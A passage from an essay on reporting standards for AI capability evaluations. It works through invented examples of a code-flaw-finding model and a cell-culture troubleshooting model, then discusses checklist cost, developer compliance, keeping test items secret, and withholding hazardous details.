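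| 8. Who checked what | Two outside reviewers checked all 60 flags on ordinary functions and confirmed none; nobody checked the other 2,940 functions |
| 9. Runs and cost | One run per function; $40 for the model and about $2,200 for review; no new flaws, so no cost per confirmed finding |

Items 2 and 3 require the developer to drop "open-source software" from the claim, because the model saw only single functions and the developer left out flaws that span several. Item 4 requires the developer to acknowledge that a flag is modest evidence of a flaw in code of this kind, with a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.30, or about 2.9. Items 6 and 7 show that if the model went through a typical program one function at a time without an automatic check, at least 98% of its flags would be wrong.

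The report can conclude only that the model flags 88% of isolated functions containing a published, self-contained memory error, and 30% of the same functions after repair. The regulator can't infer from these rates how well the model finds new flaws. The false reports aren't evidence that the model is harmless, because an attacker could discard them with an automatic check. The sensible next step is to test the model, with such a check, on flaws planted in full systems.

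### An invented biological report

Another developer claims that its model "gives beginners better than expert help with cell culture". The test behind this claim used harmless experiments, and experts answered the same questions as the model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim and user | The model helps beginners find out why an experiment failed; for the developer's own decision about safeguards |
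| 2. Positives and negatives | 150 descriptions of failed experiments, written by experts, and 150 of similar experiments that went well |
| 3. What the model was told | A written description with the relevant details, but not whether anything had gone wrong |
| 4. Hard negatives | The model invented a fault in 90 of the 150 successful experiments (60%); experts did so in 15% |
| 5. Difficulty | Named the right fault in 69 of 75 common cases and 36 of 75 rare ones, or 70% overall; experts managed 55% |
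| 6. False alarms | 60 per 100 successful experiments |
| 7. Prevalence and predictive value | Between 20% and 40% of beginners' experiments contain a fault; 21% to 38% of the model's reports would name the right one |
| 8. Who checked what | Two scientists marked all 300 of the model's answers and all the experts' answers, without knowing which were which |
| 9. Runs and cost | One run per question; $30 in total, or about $0.29 per correct diagnosis, not counting the marking |

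The model reported a fault, right or wrong, in 144 of the 150 failed experiments, and the predictive value also uses this count.

Item 4 shows that the model beats experts at troubleshooting only when someone already knows that the experiment failed. On successful experiments, the model is four times as likely as an expert to report a problem that doesn't exist, and a beginner who trusted it might throw away healthy cells. Without item 4, the developer could fairly say that the model beats experts at troubleshooting.

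Under item 3, the claim can't cover beginners, because experts wrote the descriptions and chose which details to include. The developer can conclude only that the model, given an expert's description of a failed cell culture experiment, names the fault more often than experts do. To say anything about beginners, the developer would need a trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran.

### Cost

Developers often run these evaluations under heavy time pressure, and a longer list of requirements could add to it. But much of the checklist covers information the evaluator already has, such as the selection rules, the prompts and the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers for STREAM and found that many of the criteria needed only a few sentences. Assessing a finished report can also be quick. Stahl and colleagues took a median of 19.5 minutes to check an article in *European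 Radiology* against STARD.

Testing 3,000 ordinary functions need not be expensive, because reviewers have to read only the ones the model flags. Real flaws are so rare in ordinary code that the evaluator can count every unflagged function as sound without noticeably changing the false alarm rate. At the $36 per report that Stenberg quoted, the review would cost about $2,200 for a model with a false alarm rate of 2% and about $100 for one with a rate of 0.1%.

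Measuring what a model missed takes far more work, because somebody has to plant flaws or audit code that the model did not flag. A developer without the resources to do this can still publish the results that take less work, with a narrower claim. It would be reasonable to expect the more demanding measurements only from developers who say that a model is safe to release because it lacks an ability, or who advertise that it has one.

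Getting developers to comply may be the harder problem. A journal's editors can refuse a paper that omits a required item, but developers publish their own model reports. A voluntary standard is also easy to ignore. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, a review of research on bedside ultrasound, found that only 5 of 74 studies mentioned following STARD. Regulators and large customers could play the editors' role by refusing to rely on a claim until the developer completes the checklist.

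### Secrecy

The checklist doesn't require developers to publish test items, which future models might memorise. Selection rules, counts and false alarm rates reveal very little about individual items. Reed and colleagues argue that a developer can publish one example and still keep most of the benefit of a private test.

An evaluator can also register the targets in advance but keep them private until the test is over. The evaluator can deposit the list with an outside body, or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list. Readers can later confirm that the evaluator did not swap the targets. However, readers can't tell from a hash whether the evaluator registered several lists and published only the best result, so an outside body that keeps a record of every registration offers better protection.

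Developers may also want to keep their prompts and the software around a model confidential. They can describe these in general terms and give the exact details only to an outside evaluator, but others will then find the test harder to repeat.

### Hazardous detail

Some details would help an attacker, such as an unpatched software flaw, a question about a dangerous pathogen, or the DNA sequences that a screening tool misses. Under STREAM, a developer can leave such details out of the public report without losing credit, as long as it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms this in the report. The evaluator can publish the details of a software flaw after it is fixed.

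Publishing most of the numbers in the checklist carries little risk. An evaluator can report that a screening tool missed 12 of 400 variants without naming the variants, or that a model found three flaws in a program without saying where they are. If a very high score on a dangerous task might itself attract attackers, the evaluator could report a range instead of an exact figure.

The value of an outside confirmation depends on what the outside body did. Readers learn almost nothing about the quality of the test questions from a statement that the body received them. A confirmation is far more useful if the body marks a random sample of the answers itself, checks that the negatives were as hard as the report claims, and publishes how often it disagreed with the developer.
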